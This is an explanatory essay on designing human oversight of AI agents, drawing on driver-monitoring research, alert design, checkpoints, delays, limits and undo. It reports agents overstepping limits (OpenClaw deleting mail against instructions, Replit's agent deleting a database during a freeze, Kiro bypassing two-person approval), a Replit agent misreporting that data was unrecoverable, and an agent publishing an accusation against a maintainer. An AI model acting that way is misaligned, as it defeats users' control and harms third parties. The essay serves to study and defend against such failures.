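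A graded alert starts gently and becomes stronger if the person doesn't respond. This is meant to reduce annoyance and avoid startling a driver into swerving or braking hard. In simulator experiments published in 2004, John Lee and colleagues found that drivers had a larger safety margin with graded collision warnings than with single-stage ones, and reacted inappropriately to false warnings less often.

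But the gentle stages use up lead time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American non-profit, rates the safeguards in cars that steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision. According to its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, one Nissan system gave visible and audible alerts about 6 seconds after the driver disengaged, but did not pulse the brakes as a third type of alert until about 21 seconds. Seven other systems did not combine two types of alert within the first 15 seconds.

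The lead time limits how long an escalating alert can stay gentle. If the alert comes 20 seconds before the point of no return, and the supervisor needs 15 seconds to recover and stop the agent, the system has 5 seconds to get the supervisor's attention. A small badge would be a reasonable first alert if an agent has misnamed a draft, because missing it does no permanent harm. If an agent is deleting files, the system should start with its strongest alert.

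### Detecting an inattentive supervisor

A driver-monitoring system can miss inattention, or it can warn a driver who is paying attention. Making it more sensitive reduces misses but increases false warnings. DiMatteo, Berry and Czarnecki (2020), in *Requirements for Monitoring Inattention of the Responsible Human in an Autonomous Vehicle*, describe this trade-off in terms of recall, the share of inattentive moments the monitor detects, and precision, the share of its warnings that are justified.

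They found that researchers usually judge such monitors by scores that treat the two errors as equally bad. But a needless chime is a nuisance, while a missed sleeping driver could be fatal. They recommend a standard score in which the designer can give recall more weight:

score = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

where β is the cost of a missed lapse divided by the cost of a needless warning.

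Suppose monitor A detects 95% of lapses but only 30% of its warnings are justified, while monitor B detects 70% of lapses and 90% of its warnings are justified. If missed lapses and false alarms are weighted equally (β = 1), B has the higher F-score, 0.79 to 0.46. If missed lapses are weighted five times as heavily (β = 5), A has the higher score, 0.88 to 0.71. The usual comparison, with equal weights, would therefore select B, which misses six times as many lapses as A.

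Choosing A makes sense only if drivers keep responding to its warnings, 70% of which are needless. DiMatteo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a warning that sounds too often, but they did not measure this. They suggest testing how quickly each warning loses its effect as it becomes more frequent. They also propose giving the driver something to do instead of sounding another chime. For example, the car could announce that it is about to switch off cruise control and wait for the driver to confirm. They cite aviation, where accidents fell after designers began keeping pilots more involved in the 1990s, but many other things about flying changed over the same period.

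A monitor needs to be fast as well as accurate. DiMatteo and colleagues describe one whose accuracy rose from about 62% to 92% as its designers added data such as heart rate, posture and facial expression. Processing the extra data also lengthened the time between estimates, and a crash could happen between them.

Car testers have started to check for both false warnings and missed lapses in attention. In What Car?'s *Driver monitoring systems 2025*, a driver first covered a route while paying full attention, to see whether the car gave false warnings, and then repeated it while looking away for up to five seconds at a time. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) lets the European crash-testing programme withhold a car's driver-monitoring score if drivers would find the system seriously unacceptable.

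Many drivers seem willing to put up with distraction alerts. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) surveyed 3,475 owners of cars with a camera that watches the driver. Of those who used the system, 97% had received at least one distraction alert in the previous 30 days, and they considered some of the alerts false. Even so, 87% of owners said they had the system on for most or all of their drives. The survey does not show that the alerts made them drive more attentively.

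### What drivers learn from escalating warnings

Mueller and colleagues studied how drivers adapt to warnings over time. They lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to each of 14 people who had never used a system like Autopilot, and recorded their driving for a month. The car used small turning forces on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver was attentive.

If the car detected no force on the steering wheel for a while, it showed an icon, a written instruction and a flashing blue light, all on the central screen. This silent first stage could last about 15 seconds. The car then sounded one tone, then two, and finally a continuous tone while it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. It sometimes skipped stages, and drivers could stop the sequence by nudging the wheel or using a control on it.

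The drivers received 3,858 alerts in 12,161 miles on Autopilot, and 98% of the alerts ended at the silent stage. Their behaviour changed considerably over the month:

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Driver already had a hand on the wheel when the alert began | 80% | 43% |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel, if both were off | 2.8 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

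Escalated alerts fell by 64%, but silent alerts rose by 26%. Around the silent alerts, drivers spent more time with both hands off the wheel and looked away from the road more often. Drivers who let go of the wheel again after an alert did so about a second sooner than in the first week. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do other things before the car responded more forcefully.

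Drivers took 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel in both weeks. The silent alerts got about 0.4 seconds shorter, but a driver could end one by nudging the wheel with a knee. Drivers therefore learned to avoid the penalty over the month of practice, but there was no sign that they regained control any sooner.

The alerts drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road or mirrors 77% of the time before a silent alert and 56% during it. Their time looking at the central screen, where the alert appeared, rose from 12% to 32%. Designers could avoid much of this by putting the alert in the driver's line of sight or using sound.

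About half of the silent alerts came when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Those alerts were unnecessary for getting a hand on the wheel, but they may have been useful if the driver was looking at a phone. The car's monitoring system did not use its cabin camera at the time, so it could not distinguish a driver looking at a phone from one watching the road.

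These results come from a small group, and 12 of the 16 lockouts involved one person. The drivers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car, and the study had no comparison group without warnings. The researchers examined only the time around alerts, so they could not tell whether drivers became more or less attentive over whole trips. They also did not measure how well drivers responded to hazards.

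Mueller says in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that escalating warnings are very effective at changing behaviour, but that drivers need better safeguards to make them more attentive. IIHS's president, David Harkey, blames how these systems define attention. He argues that if a car treats "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" as attention, drivers will learn to nudge the wheel.

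A company could easily make the same mistake with people who supervise AI agents. A button marked "I'm still here" would test only whether the supervisor can click it. Asking what the agent has just changed would be a better test, because the supervisor would have to look at the work to answer. Answering would also take more effort, so the question would have to be rare enough that people don't start guessing.

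### Errors that agents correct themselves

Even a correct alert can be unnecessary if the agent is about to fix the error. In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed the airport code "SEA" there. It noticed the mistake on the next step, and three steps later it reopened the airline's site to resume the search. An alert at the first wrong click would have interrupted the supervisor for very little benefit.

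Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,403 such errors from 1,259 runs and recorded whether the agent later resolved each one without help. Two language models labelled the errors independently, and three researchers checked every label. Agents resolved 725 of the errors, or 52%:

| | Desktop and browser tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Resolved by the agent | 659 (54.8%) | 66 (32.8%) |
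| Median steps from error to recovery | 2 | 3 |
| Longest recovery | 78 steps | 48 steps |

This looks much more encouraging than the studies of failed runs described earlier, but Duan and colleagues included successful runs too.

Agents that fixed only some of their errors usually still failed the task. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they had resolved all their errors, 18.0% when they had resolved only some, and 20.6% when they had resolved none. A supervisor who sees an agent fix one mistake therefore has little reason to assume that the rest of its work is sound.

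For the desktop and browser tasks, a monitor that waited two steps before alerting the supervisor would avoid roughly a quarter of its alerts, because the agent would already have resolved those errors. Whether it can afford to wait depends on the lead time:

longest wait = lead time − recovery time − stop delay

Suppose a monitor detects an error 10 seconds after it begins, and the harm becomes permanent 50 seconds later. If recovery and stopping take 15 seconds, the monitor can wait 35 seconds before alerting the supervisor. At 5 seconds a step, that gives the agent seven steps to correct itself, more than most successful recoveries took. But if the agent's next step is to place an order or delete a database, the monitor should not wait.

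Duan and colleagues did not separate reversible errors from irreversible ones. They counted an error as resolved once the agent had removed either the error or the obstacle it created for the task, which could be done by finding another way to finish. An agent could therefore count as having recovered even if its mistake had permanently changed something unrelated to the task. They also measured recovery in steps, not seconds, so their results don't show how much of a recovery window those steps took up.

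They then built a program to predict, from the last five steps, whether an agent would resolve an error. It identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent would leave unresolved, depending on the model running the agent, so at least a quarter would have gone without help. About 70% of its warnings were right. The researchers gave the program errors they had already identified. In practice, another program would first have to detect each error, and it would raise false alarms of its own.

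Nobody intervened in these runs, so the study doesn't show whether an interruption would have helped. Its agents also used older models. On the desktop and browser tasks, the share of errors that agents recovered from on their own ranged from 45.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% with the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a company would need to measure the rate for the model it uses.

### Displays for a returning supervisor

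Once an alert brings the supervisor back, the display determines how much they have to work out for themselves. Gartenberg and colleagues studied how people rebuild situation awareness after an interruption, including while guiding several simulated vehicles. After returning, people took longer to resume, looked at more objects for less time each, and were more likely to look again at things they had already seen. The study did not test whether a display could speed up this recovery.

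Marking what has changed could save some of that searching. St. John, Smallman and colleagues tested this with people who were interrupted while monitoring a busy airspace on a screen. Unlike many studies of displays, theirs measured how quickly people recovered. An automatically compiled list of significant changes helped them catch up faster. A replay of what they had missed didn't speed up recovery, perhaps because they still had to spot the changes themselves while the real situation moved on.

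St. John and Smallman later recommended that displays detect changes automatically, announce them unobtrusively, list them in order of importance, and make the details easy to reach. For an AI agent, the list might begin with actions nobody can undo, then show pending actions, then routine edits. Software can easily detect an aircraft's change of course, but it may not be able to tell which of an agent's 40 file edits matters.

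A change list could also lengthen the tolerable lapse. In the earlier example with a 60-second window, a supervisor who needs half a second to catch up for each second away can lapse for 30 seconds. If a change list cut the catch-up time to a tenth of a second for each second away, the limit would rise to 41 seconds. Nobody has measured how much catch-up time a change list saves people who supervise agents.

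The list should come from the commands and files themselves, because an agent's own account of its work can leave out evidence of an error.

### Keeping the supervisor near the work

Another approach is to make people less likely to leave. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent for errors but mostly found its reasoning log hard to follow. One regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it. Eleven switched to other work while waiting, and some stayed away longer than they intended.

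The researchers built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's window. A second AI model reads the agent's work as it appears and lists choices that the user's instructions left open, such as the formula for deciding how many dishes a party needs. It also suggests ideas to explore. The user can ask questions in the panel, but Sidecar cannot change the agent's work. The panel shows suggestions in small text without pop-ups because the people interviewed wanted help they could ignore.

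Sixteen people then completed two tasks of about 15 minutes each, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short videos and half built small web tools. A typical wait for the agent lasted a little over a minute. The researchers logged where participants spent that time and asked them to rate the experience from 1 to 7:

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
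| Waits in which participants left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Median rating: involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Median rating: attention felt fragmented | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Median rating: mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six participants said Sidecar helped them notice unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One realised the agent was building the wrong kind of game and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same participant had not understood what the agent was doing until the finished interface appeared.

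These are promising examples of earlier intervention, but the experiment measured engagement, not how quickly people recovered from errors. The researchers did not plant mistakes or compare how many mistakes people found with and without the panel. All the participants worked at a large technology company, and five said novelty was one reason for their interest.

The rise in mental demand could become a problem over a full working day. Participants had to interpret each suggestion and relate it to what the agent was doing, and some felt overwhelmed when new ones arrived before they had dealt with the last. If that effort tires people, they may stop reading the suggestions, as many users have stopped reading permission prompts. Pu and colleagues think some of the extra demand may have come from learning the tool in a short session, and propose testing it over days or weeks.

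Sidecar's small text next to the agent's window can help someone who has stayed, but it will not reach someone who has switched tabs or left the room. An urgent error still needs a sound or a message to the person's phone.

Even the people who stayed on the page did not necessarily watch the agent. Many said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main window, so if Sidecar's model missed a dangerous command, they could have missed it too.

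## Can the machine be made to wait, stop or undo?

Alerts and displays help a supervisor respond sooner. A designer can also change the machine so that a late response does less harm, or none. The table shows four ways to do this.

| Method | How it works | If the supervisor is away | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The machine waits for a person's approval before an irreversible action | The work waits | Idle time, and a person's attention for every approval |
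| Delayed execution | The machine announces an action and carries it out later unless someone cancels it | The action goes ahead when the delay ends | Intended actions take longer too |
| Limit on rate or size | Software blocks actions that are too fast, too large or too numerous | Harm builds up only to the limit | Legitimate bulk work slows down |
| Recoverable operation | The machine keeps whatever it would take to reverse the action | Someone can reverse it later, until the copy expires | Storage, and the loss of any work newer than the copy |

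### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected the open-source AI agent OpenClaw to her email. According to her posts, quoted in Willison (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. But her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent shortens its record of the conversation to make room, and her instruction was lost.

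The agent began clearing out old mail. Yue's screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands. She finally ran to the computer hosting the agent and stopped it there. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she lost more than 200 emails.

Yue was paying attention and knew what she wanted, so the problem was the delay in stopping the agent. That delay lasted about two minutes from her first order, plus the time she took to run to the computer. Someone replying on X claimed that the single word "stop" would have halted the agent (PC Gamer, 2026). OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* supports this claim. Before that change, the program recognised only the command "/stop" and six words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt), and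 the word had to be the entire message. "STOP OPENCLAW" did not match, so the program probably passed it to the agent as ordinary conversation.

The change added both of Yue's phrases that begin with "stop". Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) also list "do not do that" and stop words in other languages. The message still has to match a phrase exactly, presumably so that a request like "remind me to stop at the chemist" doesn't halt the agent. But someone in a panic might easily type "stop deleting my emails", which isn't one of the phrases in the code change.

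A stop button avoids this problem because it has only one meaning. OpenClaw already had one in its browser interface, but Yue was using a chat app. A button also fails if the connection is lost. In an older case that Wang and colleagues collected, a German man's Amazon Alexa began playing music at full volume at 2 a.m. while he was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and the music played until police entered the flat and unplugged the device. People in these incidents generally regained control by bypassing the interface they had used to give instructions.

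A supervisor therefore needs a way to stop the agent without its cooperation. One option is to cut off its access to the account or server it is damaging. Yue could have tried using her phone to revoke OpenClaw's access to her email, but finding the right setting might have taken longer than running to the computer. The supervisor should find and test that control before starting the agent.

### Checkpoints an agent cannot skip

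Yue told her agent to wait for her approval before deleting mail, but nothing outside the agent enforced that instruction. In July 2025, the software company Replit's coding agent similarly deleted a production database despite its user's declared freeze on all changes. Wang and colleagues describe such a prohibition as a request that the agent weighs against others, not a boundary it can't cross.

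An enforced checkpoint withholds the ability to act. An email agent could have permission to read and label messages but not delete them, while a separate program deletes only what the user has approved. If the agent loses the instruction to wait, it still can't delete anything. The same approach would have helped a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, which instead bought a dozen for about $31. Without access to his payment card, the agent could only have returned a list.

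An agent with too much access can also bypass a checkpoint. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, normally requires two people to approve changes to its live systems. In December 2025, its coding agent Kiro was working on a bug with an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass this requirement. Kiro deleted the environment to recreate it, which took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. An agent should therefore have its own, narrower permissions instead of using those of the person who assigned the task.

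### What happens when nobody answers

Suppose a supervisor leaves work at 6 p.m. on Friday and returns at 9 a.m. on Monday. Just after she leaves, an agent decides to delete a storage volume. With a checkpoint, the deletion waits 63 hours and she refuses it on Monday morning. If the agent instead gives 24 hours' notice and proceeds unless stopped, it deletes the volume on Saturday evening.

If the connection to the supervisor fails, an agent that needs approval at a checkpoint will wait, while one that relies on a stop button will keep running. When Claude Code gained a feature for controlling it from a phone, Willison found the feature unreliable, but it seemed to require approval for every new action, so an unreliable connection would mostly cause delays.

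Waiting for approval can delay an agent's work considerably. Suppose an agent takes 20 irreversible actions a day, one in 1,000 of them is harmful, and the supervisor takes 15 minutes on average to approve each. The agent waits five hours a day. If it proceeded after two minutes without a reply, it would wait at most 40 minutes a day. But if the supervisor is away for more than two minutes on 40% of requests, one harmful action gets through every 125 days on average. Over those 125 days, always waiting for approval adds about 540 hours of delay compared with the two-minute limit. That is worthwhile if the harmful action would do more damage than the delay, assuming the supervisor recognises the error when asked. The delay matters less if the agent can do other work in the meantime.

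### Judging an action before it happens

A checkpoint gives someone the chance to prevent an error but doesn't guarantee that they will decide correctly. Canale and Soulis (2026) tested this in *ReplayRCA* with AI models as overseers, which could not look away.

The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they handled late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, a cancelled order or an email to a customer, the program showed an overseer everything the agent had done so far and what it was about to do. The overseer could let the action proceed or replace it with another. It could intervene only once per run, and didn't know whether the run would fail. A run contained 17 of these checkpoints on average.

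To score an intervention, the researchers restored the simulation to the moment before the agent's action, replaced that action, and let the same agent continue five times. They compared the results with five continuations from the original action. If the agent succeeded four times after the replacement and once after its original action, the intervention raised the success rate by 60 percentage points. This comparison keeps an overseer from getting credit for correcting errors the agent would have fixed by itself.

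Five overseers each saw 62 runs that had been heading for failure and 25 that had been heading for success:

| AI overseer | Failing runs in which it intervened (of 62) | Average gain in success rate on failing runs | Successful runs it interrupted (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 45.5 points | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 43.5 points | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 35.5 points | 1 |
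| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 32.9 points | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 30.6 points | 3 |

The overseers intervened in almost every failing run but raised the success rate by only 31 to 46 percentage points. There was room for a much larger gain, because the agents had succeeded only 3.5% of the time when they restarted unaided from their first checkpoint. The overseers evidently found it easier to tell that a run needed help than to choose the right time and action to save it.

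GPT-6.1 Sol showed the clearest gap between live oversight and correction in hindsight, and none of the other three models that took both tests showed a significant one. When it was given the same 62 runs in full and told that they had failed, its corrections gained 45.2 points. During live oversight, it tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions on failing runs made the agent read something, such as an order or a policy. The agent then had to make the important decision itself and could repeat its mistake.

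A poorly chosen correction can also make things worse. In one of the reviews after the fact, most models repaired the run by rewriting an incomplete email to the customer. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund amount, and the agent then failed in all five attempts, although it had succeeded in three of five when continuing from its original action.

Poor judgement does not explain the whole shortfall, because some runs contained several mistakes and each overseer could change only one action. An overseer that blocked a bad refund also got no credit if the agent later failed for another reason. A human supervisor could hold the action for an hour, look up the order or ask a colleague. The experiment included no people, and 41 of the 62 failures came from one agent, so the results do not predict how well a person would do.

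They also come from a set of runs in which an unusually high share, 71%, were heading for failure. If only one run in 100 failed, an overseer that interrupted 12% of successful runs, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did, would make about 12 needless interventions for every justified one. Needless interventions did no measurable harm in this simulation, but a person who had to review each one would have the same problem as with false alerts.

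The number of checkpoints is also a problem for people, since someone who supervised ten such runs in a day would face about 170 decisions. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people were refusing only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts. The usual advice is to reserve approvals for irreversible actions, but roughly one step in four in this back office was irreversible. A shop could cut approvals by making more actions reversible, for example by holding small refunds for an hour before paying them.

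### Delayed execution

With "Undo Send", Gmail waits up to 30 seconds before sending an email, and the user can cancel during that time. Gmail cannot retrieve the email after it has gone out.

A delay adds directly to the tolerable lapse:

tolerable lapse = recovery window + delay − recovery time − stop delay

In the earlier example with a 9-second window, even an attentive supervisor was 6 seconds late. A 30-second delay would allow a lapse of 24 seconds, and a 24-hour delay would allow almost a day.

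The extra time helps only if someone finds out about the pending action. In one incident, an attacker got into the dashboard of an AI trading agent and entered deceptive instructions to move funds. According to Wang and colleagues, nobody saw the queued instructions until 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, had left the wallet.

AWS uses a better kind of delay for encryption keys. Deleting a key makes any data encrypted with it permanently unreadable, so AWS waits 7 to 30 days before deleting one. Programs cannot use the key during that time, so anything that still depends on it starts to fail while the owner can still cancel the deletion. An owner who cancels in time may have a temporary outage but does not lose the data.

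Delays work well for actions that are rarely urgent, such as deleting a database or closing an account, but poorly for a trade that depends on the current price or a refund to a customer waiting at the counter.

### Limits and trading halts

When harm accumulates with each action, a limit on speed reduces the damage done before anyone responds. If OpenClaw had been able to delete only 10 emails a minute, Yue would have lost about 20 in the two minutes between her first and last orders. A limit on total deletions can protect her even if she never looks. For example, the program could stop after 50 deletions and wait for approval.

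Limits on speed don't prevent an error that takes only one action. PocketOS lost its database to a single command, and the $31 purchase of eggs would have passed almost any spending limit. Limits also interfere with legitimate work, since someone who wants to clear out 10,000 old emails has to wait or raise the limit.

Stock exchanges rely on limits because prices can collapse faster than people can work out why. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. A joint report by two US regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, found that selling pressure had eased during the pause and buyers had returned.

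During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, trading in E-Mini S&P 500 futures paused automatically for five seconds, which was too short for anyone to diagnose the crash. The pause worked because it gave other traders, many of them computer programs, time to place new orders. But it covered only that contract. Many individual shares kept falling, and some briefly traded for a penny.

US exchanges now also pause trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds. On 24 August 2015, these limits halted trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to price funds that held the halted shares.

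Once an AI agent hits a limit, it should stay stopped until a person has looked at what it was doing. A market may behave differently after a pause because new buyers have arrived, but an agent that resumes after five seconds will probably carry on with the same plan.

The limit also has to be automatic. Knight Capital's $2 million limit did nothing to stop its runaway trading, because no software enforced it.

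### When stopping is dangerous

A car that stops in a motorway lane can cause a crash, so the rules for automated lane keeping make the car continue driving for a while before it stops. Pulling over can also be the wrong response. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

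Stopping and staying put would have been safer, although pulling over is safer after most minor collisions on a busy road. Which fallback is safe therefore depends on the situation, and the machine may misjudge the situation just when it needs the fallback. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the fallback its own sensors and power supply and having it check for people around and under the vehicle before moving. Such a fallback costs more and needs separate testing.

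The machine must also remain safe after it has stopped, for as long as it takes someone to arrive. A nuclear reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so its fallback includes hours or days of cooling. A car stopped on a hard shoulder may be safe for ten minutes but not overnight.

Software can often discard unfinished changes when it is stopped, which vehicles cannot do. A database can group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. If an agent is moving customer records between two parts of a database in one transaction and a supervisor stops it halfway, the database discards the unfinished changes and every record stays where it was. The supervisor can therefore stop the agent first and investigate afterwards. But the transaction covers only the database. If the agent has already emailed customers to say their accounts have moved, those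 emails will be wrong.

### Undo and backups

It is less clear than the reports suggest that Yue's emails were permanently lost. Wang and colleagues call the deletion irreversible, but the title of AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent reportedly "tried to delete" emails. Yue's screenshot shows the agent planning to "trash" everything in the inbox older than 15 February that it hadn't marked to keep. If it did only that, she had time to recover the messages, because Gmail keeps messages in the trash for 30 days unless the user empties it, according to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*.

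Soft deletion, in which the system hides an item and removes it only later, would have extended Yue's recovery window from minutes to a month. But an agent that can also empty the trash can end that window at once. Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email* describes a further protection for accounts run by an organisation. An administrator can restore messages for 25 days after permanent deletion, except for drafts and messages deleted from the spam folder. The agent normally works with the user's permissions, not the administrator's, so it cannot remove this protection.

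The deletion of a user's database by Replit's AI agent shows why users shouldn't accept an agent's word that data is gone. The agent admitted the deletion to the user, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software company community SaaStr, and told him that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried one anyway and reported that it had worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have spent days rebuilding the records by hand.

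A copy had survived, as at PocketOS, but the customer did not know whether it was usable. A company can avoid this uncertainty by regularly restoring a backup as a test, which also shows how long restoration takes. It should keep at least one copy that the agent's credentials cannot reach. It also has to keep copies for longer than errors usually stay hidden, since backups kept for 30 days cannot repair a record whose corruption is found after 40 days.

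Restoring a backup also removes good work done since it was made. With one backup a day, a company loses 12 hours of work on average. Keeping deleted data conflicts with customers' requests to erase their information.

### What undo cannot reach

Microsoft's Copilot assistant kept returning material from more than 20,000 GitHub software repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Some of it contained passwords and access keys. Owners could disable and replace a leaked key, but they could not undo the disclosure of code that someone had already read.

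Effects on other people are just as hard to reverse. In February 2026, the volunteer Scott Shambaugh rejected code that an OpenClaw agent had submitted to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. The agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. It later posted an apology, but people had already read the accusation. Willison notes that some people doubted the agent had acted on its own, since its owner could easily have told it to write the post. Either way, Shambaugh had never agreed to deal with the agent and had no controls to stop it.

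Wang and colleagues found that the person who delegates a task, the person it harms and the person who must repair the damage are often different people. This weakens the case for relying on undo, because whoever can reverse an action may not know it has hurt anyone. The gym member who lost a place on a waiting list had no reason to suspect an AI agent, and the agent's user had little reason to check whether it had harmed a stranger.

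A checkpoint is most worthwhile for these actions. An agent can draft a blog post or prepare a file of customer records without harming anyone, as long as it cannot publish the post or send the file until a person has read it. If soft deletion, delays and limits cover most other actions, that person will have fewer approval requests to answer and more time to read each one.
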